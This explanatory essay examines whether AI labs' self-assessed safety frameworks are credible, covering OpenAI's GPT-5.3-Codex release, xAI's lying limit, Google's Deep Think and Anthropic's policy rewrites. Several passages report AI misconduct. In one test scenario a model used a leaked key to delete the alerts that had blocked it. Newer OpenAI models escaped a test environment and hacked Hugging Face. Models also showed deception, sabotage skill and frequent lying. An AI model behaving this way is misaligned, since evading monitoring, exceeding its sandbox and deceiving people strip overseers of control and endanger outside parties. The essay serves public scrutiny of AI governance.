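# "Grading Their Own Homework": The Charge Against AI Labs' Self-Assessed Safety Frameworks

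## The charge, its origin and its use at the 2023 Bletchley summit

The charge is that the companies building the most capable AI models judge for themselves whether they have followed their own safety rules. Americans usually call this "grading their own homework", while the British say "marking". These companies, known as AI labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The rules are their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous abilities a lab tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them.

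### What a safety framework promises

Most frameworks rest on if-then promises. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has one about biological and chemical weapons, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reproduces the wording. The promise takes effect at a threshold, a level of ability at which a safeguard becomes compulsory. If OpenAI's testers find that a new model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, OpenAI may not release the model until it has put in place safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A higher threshold covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. For those, OpenAI promises safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release.

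Someone has to decide what counts as "meaningful" help and when a risk is "sufficiently" small. Under the framework, that someone is OpenAI.

METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, and they don't all work like the OpenAI example. Nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, a slightly different nine give conditions for holding back a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

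These promises were voluntary at first. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now require the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. But Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that lawmakers built on what the industry was already doing, and left the companies to decide what the frameworks contain and to do the checking.

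### Four tasks under one phrase

A pupil who marks his own homework usually has an answer key that a teacher wrote, but a lab with a safety framework also writes the key. The lab does four jobs that an outsider could in principle do instead: it writes the rule, tests the model, judges whether the lab complied, and reports the result. The phrase "grading their own homework" covers all four, which matters because a reform can take one job away from the lab and leave it the other three.

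A lab that writes its own rule has a reason to set the threshold high or word it loosely, since safeguards cost money and delay gives rivals time. For example, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, some frameworks now allow a lab to lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The argument for this is that total risk would hardly rise. But a lab can't easily measure a competitor's model or be confident that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and it saves money if it decides that both conditions are met.

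In testing, the conflict of interest mostly affects how much effort goes into looking for dangerous abilities. Such an ability may show up only after testers have searched for the right prompts, given the model tools and trained it further on the task. *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* (Henshall, 2024), an article in TIME, describes METR's staff working this way. A team that stops early can honestly report a reassuring result, and a lab racing to release has a reason to stop early. Bringing in outsiders only partly helps. Labs had no obligation to give METR access, so testers who criticised a lab risked losing it, and METR's policy director told Henshall that its work was better thought of as research collaboration than as external oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that labs could still substantially influence the timing, scope and publication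 of outside assessments that used non-public information.

A lab complies with its safety framework if it does what the framework requires. The framework is adequate if following it would keep the risk acceptably low, so a lab can comply fully with a weak framework. The people who would have to announce a breach work for the company whose product the announcement would delay, and outsiders can't easily check compliance because the evidence is held inside the lab. To address this, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that an independent body do the checking.

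Labs also choose what the public sees. Brundage and colleagues complain that readers can rarely tell from published material whether a company has softened or withheld bad findings. Some evidence does favor the labs. The research group Epoch AI compared developers' self-reported scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with its own runs of models released between 2023 and 2025. Most scores matched closely, and systematic exaggeration looked rare. This counts against the crude version of the charge, that labs simply make their numbers up, but it probably doesn't show much about safety testing. Outsiders can rerun GPQA, where labs want a high score, but they often can't repeat tests of whether a model can help with bioweapons, where a low score suits the lab.

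### Leveson and the newspapers

The phrase was used in British politics well before AI became a political issue there. Lord Justice Leveson, a senior judge, led a public inquiry into the press after the hacking of a murdered teenager's phone caused national revulsion. When he presented his report on 29 November 2012, almost everyone accepted that the Press Complaints Commission, the industry's existing regulator, had failed. Lord Hunt and Lord Black had proposed a replacement based on contracts among publishers. Leveson thought it was an improvement but rejected it because editors would sit on the main board. "It is still the industry marking its own homework," he said in a statement that the media-law site Inforrm published.

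His objection was mainly to editors judging compliance, which is narrower than the phrase suggests. He was content for serving editors to sit on a committee advising on the standards code, but wanted none of them on the body that would enforce it. He also wanted the new regulator to be independent of government and politicians as well as of the industry. The main purpose of the law he proposed was to set up a process for recognising the regulator.

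### Sunak at Bletchley

Eleven years later, the British government applied the phrase to AI labs. Sunak (2023), then prime minister, gave *Prime Minister's speech on AI* at the Royal Society on 26 October, a week before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He argued that the only people testing AI for safety were the organisations developing it, that even they did not always understand what their models might become capable of, and that they had incentives to build the best models quickest. He concluded that "we should not rely on them marking their own homework" and added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

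All of that is about testing. Sunak did not discuss who should set a lab's thresholds or judge whether the lab had respected them. (Anthropic's framework, the first of its kind, was about a month old.) He spoke about testing again in an interview during the summit, in the BBC's *Rishi Sunak* report, saying he wanted Britain and other countries to be able to do the necessary work: "There has to be governments or external people who do that work." Matt Clifford, his representative for the summit, was more explicit in PoliticsHome's *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*, published a few days before the event, where he wrote that labs could not mark their own homework "when it comes to evaluating risk".

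Sunak also said that people in the field agreed with him. In the speech he claimed that "many of those working on this would agree". In his closing statement of 2 November, in the UK Government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, he said of the companies themselves that "many of them agree". He named nobody. The same press release quotes two lab chiefs, neither of whom uses the homework phrase. Dario Amodei of Anthropic comes close to the idea, calling government capacity to measure the safety of models "critical" and hoping the new institute would promote independent evaluation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke more loosely of a collective effort to develop safety tests.

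The summit produced a statement on testing. Governments and labs agreed to work together to test the next generation of models before and after release, including for threats to national security, and governments accepted a role in seeing that outside testing happened. They also shared an ambition to build up public testing capacity and, eventually, common standards. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to do the work. The institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million in funding.

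The agreement created no legal duty, so a lab could decline to hand over a model without breaking the law. Sunak had told the Royal Society that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, objected mildly in the summit's press release that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

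Academics had been blunter the week before, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*. Kieran Zucker, a lecturer in health data science at Leeds, noted that Sunak said firms should not mark their own homework "yet seems content to continue to allow this to happen anyway". Nicole Wheeler of Birmingham and Mike Cook of King's College London disputed the premise that labs were marking their own homework. Wheeler noted that labs already hired outside consultants, and Cook said many public bodies and research groups were testing AI systems and checking developers' claims. Wheeler preferred a compulsory external evaluation as part of an approvals process. She added that governments also have a conflict of interest, which showed in a speech that promised both safety and a warm welcome for industry.

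Zucker's objection has held up best. Wheeler and Cook were right that Sunak overstated the labs' monopoly on testing, and he partly conceded this when he told the BBC that many firms had already given Britain access to unreleased models. But Bletchley left that access to each lab's discretion, which makes it a weak check. The summit also left the labs to write the rules, judge their own compliance and decide what to report.

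*Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published by the US standards agency NIST, records that the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested o1 before OpenAI released it in December 2024.

### The phrase after Bletchley

Over the next two years critics widened the complaint, often in different words. In March 2024 Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who runs the Center for AI Safety and advised xAI, told Henshall that voluntary testing could not be relied on, whether labs or METR carried it out. This objection goes well beyond Sunak's. If Hendrycks is right, changing who does the testing fixes little while testing remains voluntary. He wanted laws making labs liable for damage instead.

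In *Top AI labs aren't doing enough to ensure AI is safe*, the journalist Kahn (2024) criticized OpenAI's release of o1. OpenAI had published a system card, a document describing the model and its tested risks, but kept improving o1 during the testing, so the card did not describe the version people got. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee said that any significantly more capable version would go through the safety tests. Kahn replied that the public had no way to check this, and added that the card left out the results from the two government institutes. So even where the Bletchley arrangement had worked as designed, OpenAI still controlled its own account of the model.

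Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk. In the same December 2024 article, he complained of a "bad incentive structure" in which "you get to invent your own safety standards and enforce them". This extends the charge from judging compliance to writing the rules as well. The charge does not depend on the labs being dishonest. Tegmark told Fortune (2025) a year later that even companies with the best intentions have an incentive to rush products out ahead of competitors.

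The homework idiom became common again in 2026. Brundage and colleagues use it twice in their opening pages, once with "checking" and once with "grading". An August article by Freedman and Hadfield in Fortune (2026) used it to argue for licensed outside verifiers. There seems to be no well-known case of a current lab employee saying it, but Steven Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, has said it.

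### Grades from outside

Tegmark made the 2024 complaint as his institute published a report card of its own. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), seven academics and governance experts graded six companies on 42 indicators. They concluded that companies could not resist the pull of profit without independent oversight, and called for outsiders to validate both the labs' risk assessments and their compliance with their frameworks. The institute has repeated the exercise since, most recently in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) of that December and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) of July. The overall grades for the original six:

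| Company | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | D | D− |
| xAI | D− | D | F |

The panel and the indicators changed between editions, so small movements mean little and the written findings are more useful. In 2025 reviewers objected that the outside evaluators labs brought in were not truly independent. By July 2026 they found that the frameworks were fuller but had "weak teeth", and that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line.

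The index is a kind of outside assessment, run by an organisation whose president campaigns for binding safety law. Its reviewers work from public documents and the labs' answers to a questionnaire. They can judge from these whether a framework's thresholds are measurable, but they have much less evidence of whether a lab followed its framework for a particular model.

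## OpenAI, xAI and Google: judging whether their own rules applied

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tries to judge from outside whether the labs comply with their safety policies. Its Watchtower dashboard records changes to those policies and apparent violations. In February 2026 the group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and with it a new California law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Outsiders can examine this case more closely than most because OpenAI published both the rule and its reasons for not applying it.

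### The rule and the release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A table lists the risks at each threshold and what OpenAI must do about them. One entry for High requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment, meaning heavy use by OpenAI's own staff. Misalignment here means the model pursues ends its developers did not intend, so these safeguards protect against the model itself. Other entries deal with criminals who might use it.

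OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reported that the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it treated the model as High. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored users and required identity checks for some.

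All of that was aimed at misuse. OpenAI also described a system to guard against misalignment, which monitored its staff's use of Codex only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged that this system would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, in which it has to show that its protections are sufficient.

OpenAI explained in a note towards the end of the card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and might suggest that a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to require the misalignment safeguards. It had meant that they were necessary when that rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this.

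### Testing the two readings

The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support, because the words "in conjunction with" appear in the column that describes the risk. The risk is that a model that is both skilled at hacking and autonomous could get past its sandboxes and monitoring, and so compromise OpenAI's ability to track every other danger. OpenAI is supposed to choose safeguards by first working out how a risk could arise in a particular deployment. If the risk requires autonomy and the model has none, a safeguard against it would serve no purpose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outsider's summary from April 2025, interprets the rule as the critics later did, but adds the word "probably".

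Still, the critics' reading fits the text better. The requirements column contains no condition about autonomy. The framework also has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which calls for a misalignment safeguards report if the model is High in any category OpenAI tracks. If the cybersecurity rule also depended on autonomy, it would add very little to that entry.

The appendix that the rule cites is a bigger problem for OpenAI. It lists claims that OpenAI could make to show that it has dealt with misalignment, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability". The suggested evidence for that claim is tests showing that the model cannot act autonomously in the way OpenAI fears. The list is only illustrative, but it treats a lack of autonomy as one way to satisfy the rule, not as a reason to set the rule aside.

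On OpenAI's reading, it could go without the safeguards as long as nobody had shown that the model was autonomous, whereas the appendix would require OpenAI to show that it wasn't. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI handled uncertainty inconsistently. It treated the model as dangerous when it couldn't rule out dangerous hacking ability, which he praised, but treated it as safe when it couldn't rule out autonomy. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI testing lead, looked into the case separately and, by Mowshowitz's account, found the company's explanations unconvincing. Model Republic reports that Adler did not think the wording was ambiguous either. It is also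 the source for his homework remark, but does not say where he made it.

### Could the model act alone?

OpenAI may have judged the model correctly even if it was wrong about the rule. The security firm Irregular tested a near-final version and reported in its *Model Evaluation* that the model completed none of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios. The model often made partial progress, but failed to keep its reasoning coherent from one stage to the next or to adapt when an early assumption turned out wrong.

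Other results in the system card point the other way. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios on OpenAI's simulated networks, while its predecessor passed 8, and OpenAI wrote that this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario the model set off so many alerts that the system blocked it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts, and completed the task. OpenAI had left the key there by mistake, and the model failed the scenario once OpenAI fixed this. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, saw the model still producing new findings on hard hacking problems after tens of hours.

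Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, found low rates of covert misbehaviour but a marked rise in skill at sabotage. It warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI made this kind of argument about autonomy.

None of this proves that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The framework defines the term as enough independence to carry out something like a major cyberattack without human direction, and sustained progress on a hacking problem falls short of that. OpenAI's conclusion is plausible, but its tests were too weak to establish it.

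An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*) that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group that oversees the framework, had confirmed the finding on autonomy. OpenAI's leadership appoints that group and can decide without it. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse, and nobody outside the company has a vote. Some months earlier, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) had argued that the framework did not commit OpenAI to any particular protective practice.

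The dispute returned in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two newer models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that the models had apparently operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now. He and others thought the models had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

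OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it agreed, and said it would publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers. Johnston conceded that the wording left room for argument, since one test for Critical refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws in this attack may not have been severe enough. The attack is poor evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older and weaker model. But it shows that within six months OpenAI had newer models, and its February defence would no longer work for them.

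### What California's law adds

Until 2026, labs were not legally required to follow their safety frameworks. California's SB 53, which took effect that January, covers large AI developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. It requires them to publish and follow frameworks that cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Developers may not make misleading statements about their compliance, and KQED notes that they must report critical safety incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

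OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. But if the Midas Project is right, the state could fine OpenAI for the February release, which no government could have done under the Bletchley or Seoul agreements.

A lab writes its own framework and checks its own compliance, and it may also interpret the framework and change it. Johnston told Nolan that SB 53 requires little of a company, which need only adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. Mowshowitz doubted that the fines would matter to OpenAI and said that, if money were the only concern, he would not delay such a model by a day to avoid them. He also saw an awkward incentive in the case, because OpenAI was exposed by making a fairly specific promise and being open about what it had not done, while a lab with a vaguer framework would have given its critics nothing to enforce.

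In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it presented as an explanation of how its practices align with legal requirements, including California's (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains in force and, according to the new document, covers some situations where the company goes further than the law requires. That could make the next dispute harder to bring, because OpenAI might argue that a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework is voluntary.

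No official finding on GPT-5.3-Codex has become public. In February, the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, but over the Hugging Face attack. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), he accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

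One allegation is nonetheless relevant to the February argument. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped their test environment, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The disputed rule was meant to make OpenAI guard against this kind of failure inside the company. No court has yet tested the claim.

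### xAI's limit on lying

According to the Midas Project's account in Model Republic, xAI's August 2025 framework explicitly ruled out releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models say things they do not believe. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because this was a coding model.

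That argument has some merit, since a test of lying in conversation may be a poor guide to the dangers of a tool that writes code. The Midas Project answered that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with coding agents, because they act as well as talk. An exception is also much more convincing if the lab writes it down before it has a model that needs it, and according to the Midas Project, the limit had no exception for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI faced no penalty under it.

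xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Model Republic calls this an "honesty rate", but also describes it as just below the threshold, which makes sense only if 49% is the rate of lying. On that reading xAI complied. It complied with a rule that lets a model lie almost half the time, so the result is much better evidence of compliance than of adequacy. A score so close to the limit might suggest that xAI trained the model until it passed, but it could equally be chance.

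### Google's updated Deep Think

In Google's case, the question was whether an update was big enough to need new tests. On 12 February 2026, Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard reasoning problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A jump of that size looks material, although a puzzle benchmark does not measure whether a model can help with weapons or hacking.

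The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done "additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after Deep Think's release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document similar to OpenAI's system cards. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this new model, which would mean that Google had cited evaluations of the wrong model.

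That inference is reasonable but unproven. Google may well have run every test its framework called for and not published the results in time. The weakness is mainly in reporting, because for at least a week people outside Google had only a spokesperson's word that the tests existed.

### A release OpenAI cancelled

Labs sometimes fail their own models in self-assessments. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

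OpenAI had also held work back earlier in the year. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused its own staff's access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. The company restored limited access after adding new tests and closer monitoring. In an interview with the journalist Alex Heath, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company had paused Astra's training for two weeks because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

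These decisions count against the strongest form of the charge, that a lab will always pass itself. Cancelling a planned release is expensive, and no law seems to have forced OpenAI to do it. But OpenAI made its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra two months after the Hugging Face attack, when another failure would have been unusually damaging, so it may not show how the company judges a borderline model when there has been no recent attack. Outsiders also don't know how far the model fell short, or whether models that OpenAI did release had come close to the same threshold.

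## Anthropic: outside reviews of a policy the company can rewrite

By May 2025, as Homewood and colleagues noted, two companies, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, had promised to commission outside checks of whether they followed their own safety frameworks. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. Under the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company commissions a third-party review about once a year, and the reviewer looks at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could check whether Anthropic published its risk assessments on time and showed them to its board, but wouldn't assess whether they were right.

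It isn't clear that any such review has taken place. Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy, which runs to May 2026, lists no completed review, and no report of one appears to have come out since. Anthropic may have had a review done privately, because it promises to commission reviews but does not promise to publish them.

The log contains a self-review from October 2024, in which Anthropic admitted four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others, which arguably required changing the policy first. It had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, and it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the safety margin the policy required. It judged that all four posed minimal risk. A lab that only wanted to look good would not have published this list.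 But in the same month, Anthropic extended the testing interval from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a looser requirement. An outside reviewer who found the same breaches could not have stopped Anthropic from making these changes.

### How a compliance review could work

Homewood and colleagues set out the choices a company would face. The reviewer could be one of the Big Four accounting firms, a law firm, a testing organisation such as METR, or a combination. The reviewer could examine only organisation charts and published policies, or also internal reports, staff interviews and the company's code. They could judge compliance against the framework as written, or first turn each promise into a specific control that the company either has or lacks. The second method takes more work, but the company would have to settle what a phrase like OpenAI's "in conjunction with"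 means before a decision about a model depended on it.

The paper offers a minimal and a comprehensive version, with a middle course between them:

| | Minimal | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Documents on how the company governs itself | Also internal reports, interviews and technical systems |
| Test of compliance | The framework as written | A detailed set of controls |
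| What the public learns | That a review happened | A summary of the findings |
| Effect of a breach | No delay | Some work waits until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months |

Anthropic's promise matches the comprehensive version on timing and leaves the other choices to Anthropic.

Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance partly because employees tend to work more carefully when they know an audit is coming. Some employees also tell auditors about problems they have kept from their managers, although others may censor themselves. Reviews take staff time and money that smaller companies may not have. They also give outsiders access to secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a misconfiguration during a security review and later exploited it to reach Capital One's banking data. They concede that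 an inaccurate review could also create a false sense of security, which would leave the public worse informed than if it had distrusted the lab.

### Scoring what the labs have promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and reasoning for each score. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. On external audit, G42 got 90%, Anthropic 75% and OpenAI 50%, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each got 10%.

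These scores measure written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues warn may not reflect what a company does. The researchers also caution that they checked whether commitments were present without judging their quality. Anthropic's 75% therefore doesn't show that anyone has audited the company. The overall scores also look harsher than they might, because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. A company that adopted the best practice of every one of its peers would still score only 54%.

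They also found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and that thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". This makes an outside review harder to do well, because a reviewer can hardly find a breach of a rule whose key term has no measurable meaning.

### Dropping the promise to pause

Two months after that study, Anthropic changed its central rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would keep the risk "below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped that commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

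The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The stricter standards are mostly in the recommendations, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The other is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and its own protections fall short of theirs. Anthropic decides whether either situation applies, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

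Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, led the rewrite. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he took "significant responsibility" for the change and wrote that he had been pushing for it for about a year. Model Republic quotes a remark that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced Anthropic into a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls under this pressure.

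His account of the pressure is strong evidence for the homework charge, since he had reason to play it down. His assurance about the results is weaker evidence, because it is another judgement from inside the company. The public can examine one of the company's decisions. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If Anthropic had found that the model crossed the threshold, it would have had to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for models of that strength, so the public got some of what that finding would have produced.

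Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted something like this in July 2024, arguing that labs would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that cut into returns. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is more forgiving. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a lab won't follow in practice, but warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

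That summer, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which NPR Illinois also carried, reported that leading companies had backed away from some safety protocols. The study was the July edition of the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute grades the labs. Seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June, and five of the companies answered the institute's questionnaire. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

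The reviewers called the weakened pause pledges at Anthropic and three other labs a "moving goalpost". Anthropic's safety framework still got the best grade, a B−, and the reviewers advised the company to reverse the retreat in version 3.0 and adopt numerical thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautioned that several panel members share the institute's concerns about catastrophic risk. That is a reason to be careful with the grades, but it matters much less for the finding about Anthropic's pause, which anyone can confirm by comparing the two versions of the policy.

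### A second framework for California

Anthropic could drop the promise without obviously breaching California's SB 53 because it had written a separate document for that law, the Frontier Compliance Framework, published just before the law took effect. According to Model Republic, this document is much thinner than the RSP and defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic describes the RSP as voluntary and says it wants to keep that policy focused on the worst catastrophic risks and deal with legal definitions and duties separately. That is a sensible reason to have two documents, but it doesn't explain why the legally binding one is weaker.

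Suppose Anthropic's tests put a new model in the highest risk tier, and Anthropic releases it before adequate safeguards are ready. Under version 2.2 of the RSP, a reviewer who checked substance as well as procedure would have recorded a breach, because Anthropic had promised not to deploy such a model without those safeguards. A reviewer using the Frontier Compliance Framework would ask whether Anthropic had assessed the model and assigned it a tier, and it had. If Model Republic has described the framework correctly, the tier doesn't bind Anthropic to any safeguard, so this reviewer would have no breach to report, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

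### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 as a way to keep what had worked in the policy and make its decisions more transparent. The old policy required the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if it paused to build safeguards while others pressed on with weaker ones, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It also argues that nobody can yet specify which tests will reveal a dangerous future model or which safeguards will suffice, so a fixed list of controls would be too rigid.

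The point about competitors is a serious reason for a lab not to promise a unilateral pause, but it doesn't justify letting the lab judge whether it has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. Anthropic writes in the policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate.

Version 3.0 replaced the old commitment with two kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, contains what Anthropic calls "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress". One goal was to build an internal method that could get past Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounties. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete in October 2026, almost three months early, based on a comparison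 Anthropic made itself.

The other new documents are Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. They cover all its publicly released models and some that only its staff use. Anthropic has to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are no safer. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment.

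Human outsiders can review these reports too, and unlike the yearly compliance check, their review covers the quality of the reasoning. Reviewers see a version with almost no redactions, must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish criticism of the company's conduct. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee Anthropic, approves the choice of reviewer and has been able to request a review since April 2026. Without such a request, a review is compulsory only if Anthropic thinks a model covered by the report has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and if Anthropic's executives, its board or the trust judge that the public version leaves out important information.

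For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR had access to a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This finding concerns whether Anthropic's judgement was right, so a procedural review would not have produced it. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's text, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

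Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research, which broadly means that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic had revised the definition in April and again in July, when it excluded cases where AI sped up research but overall progress stayed level. The revisions did not stop Anthropic from declaring the threshold met, though a sceptic might have expected them to.

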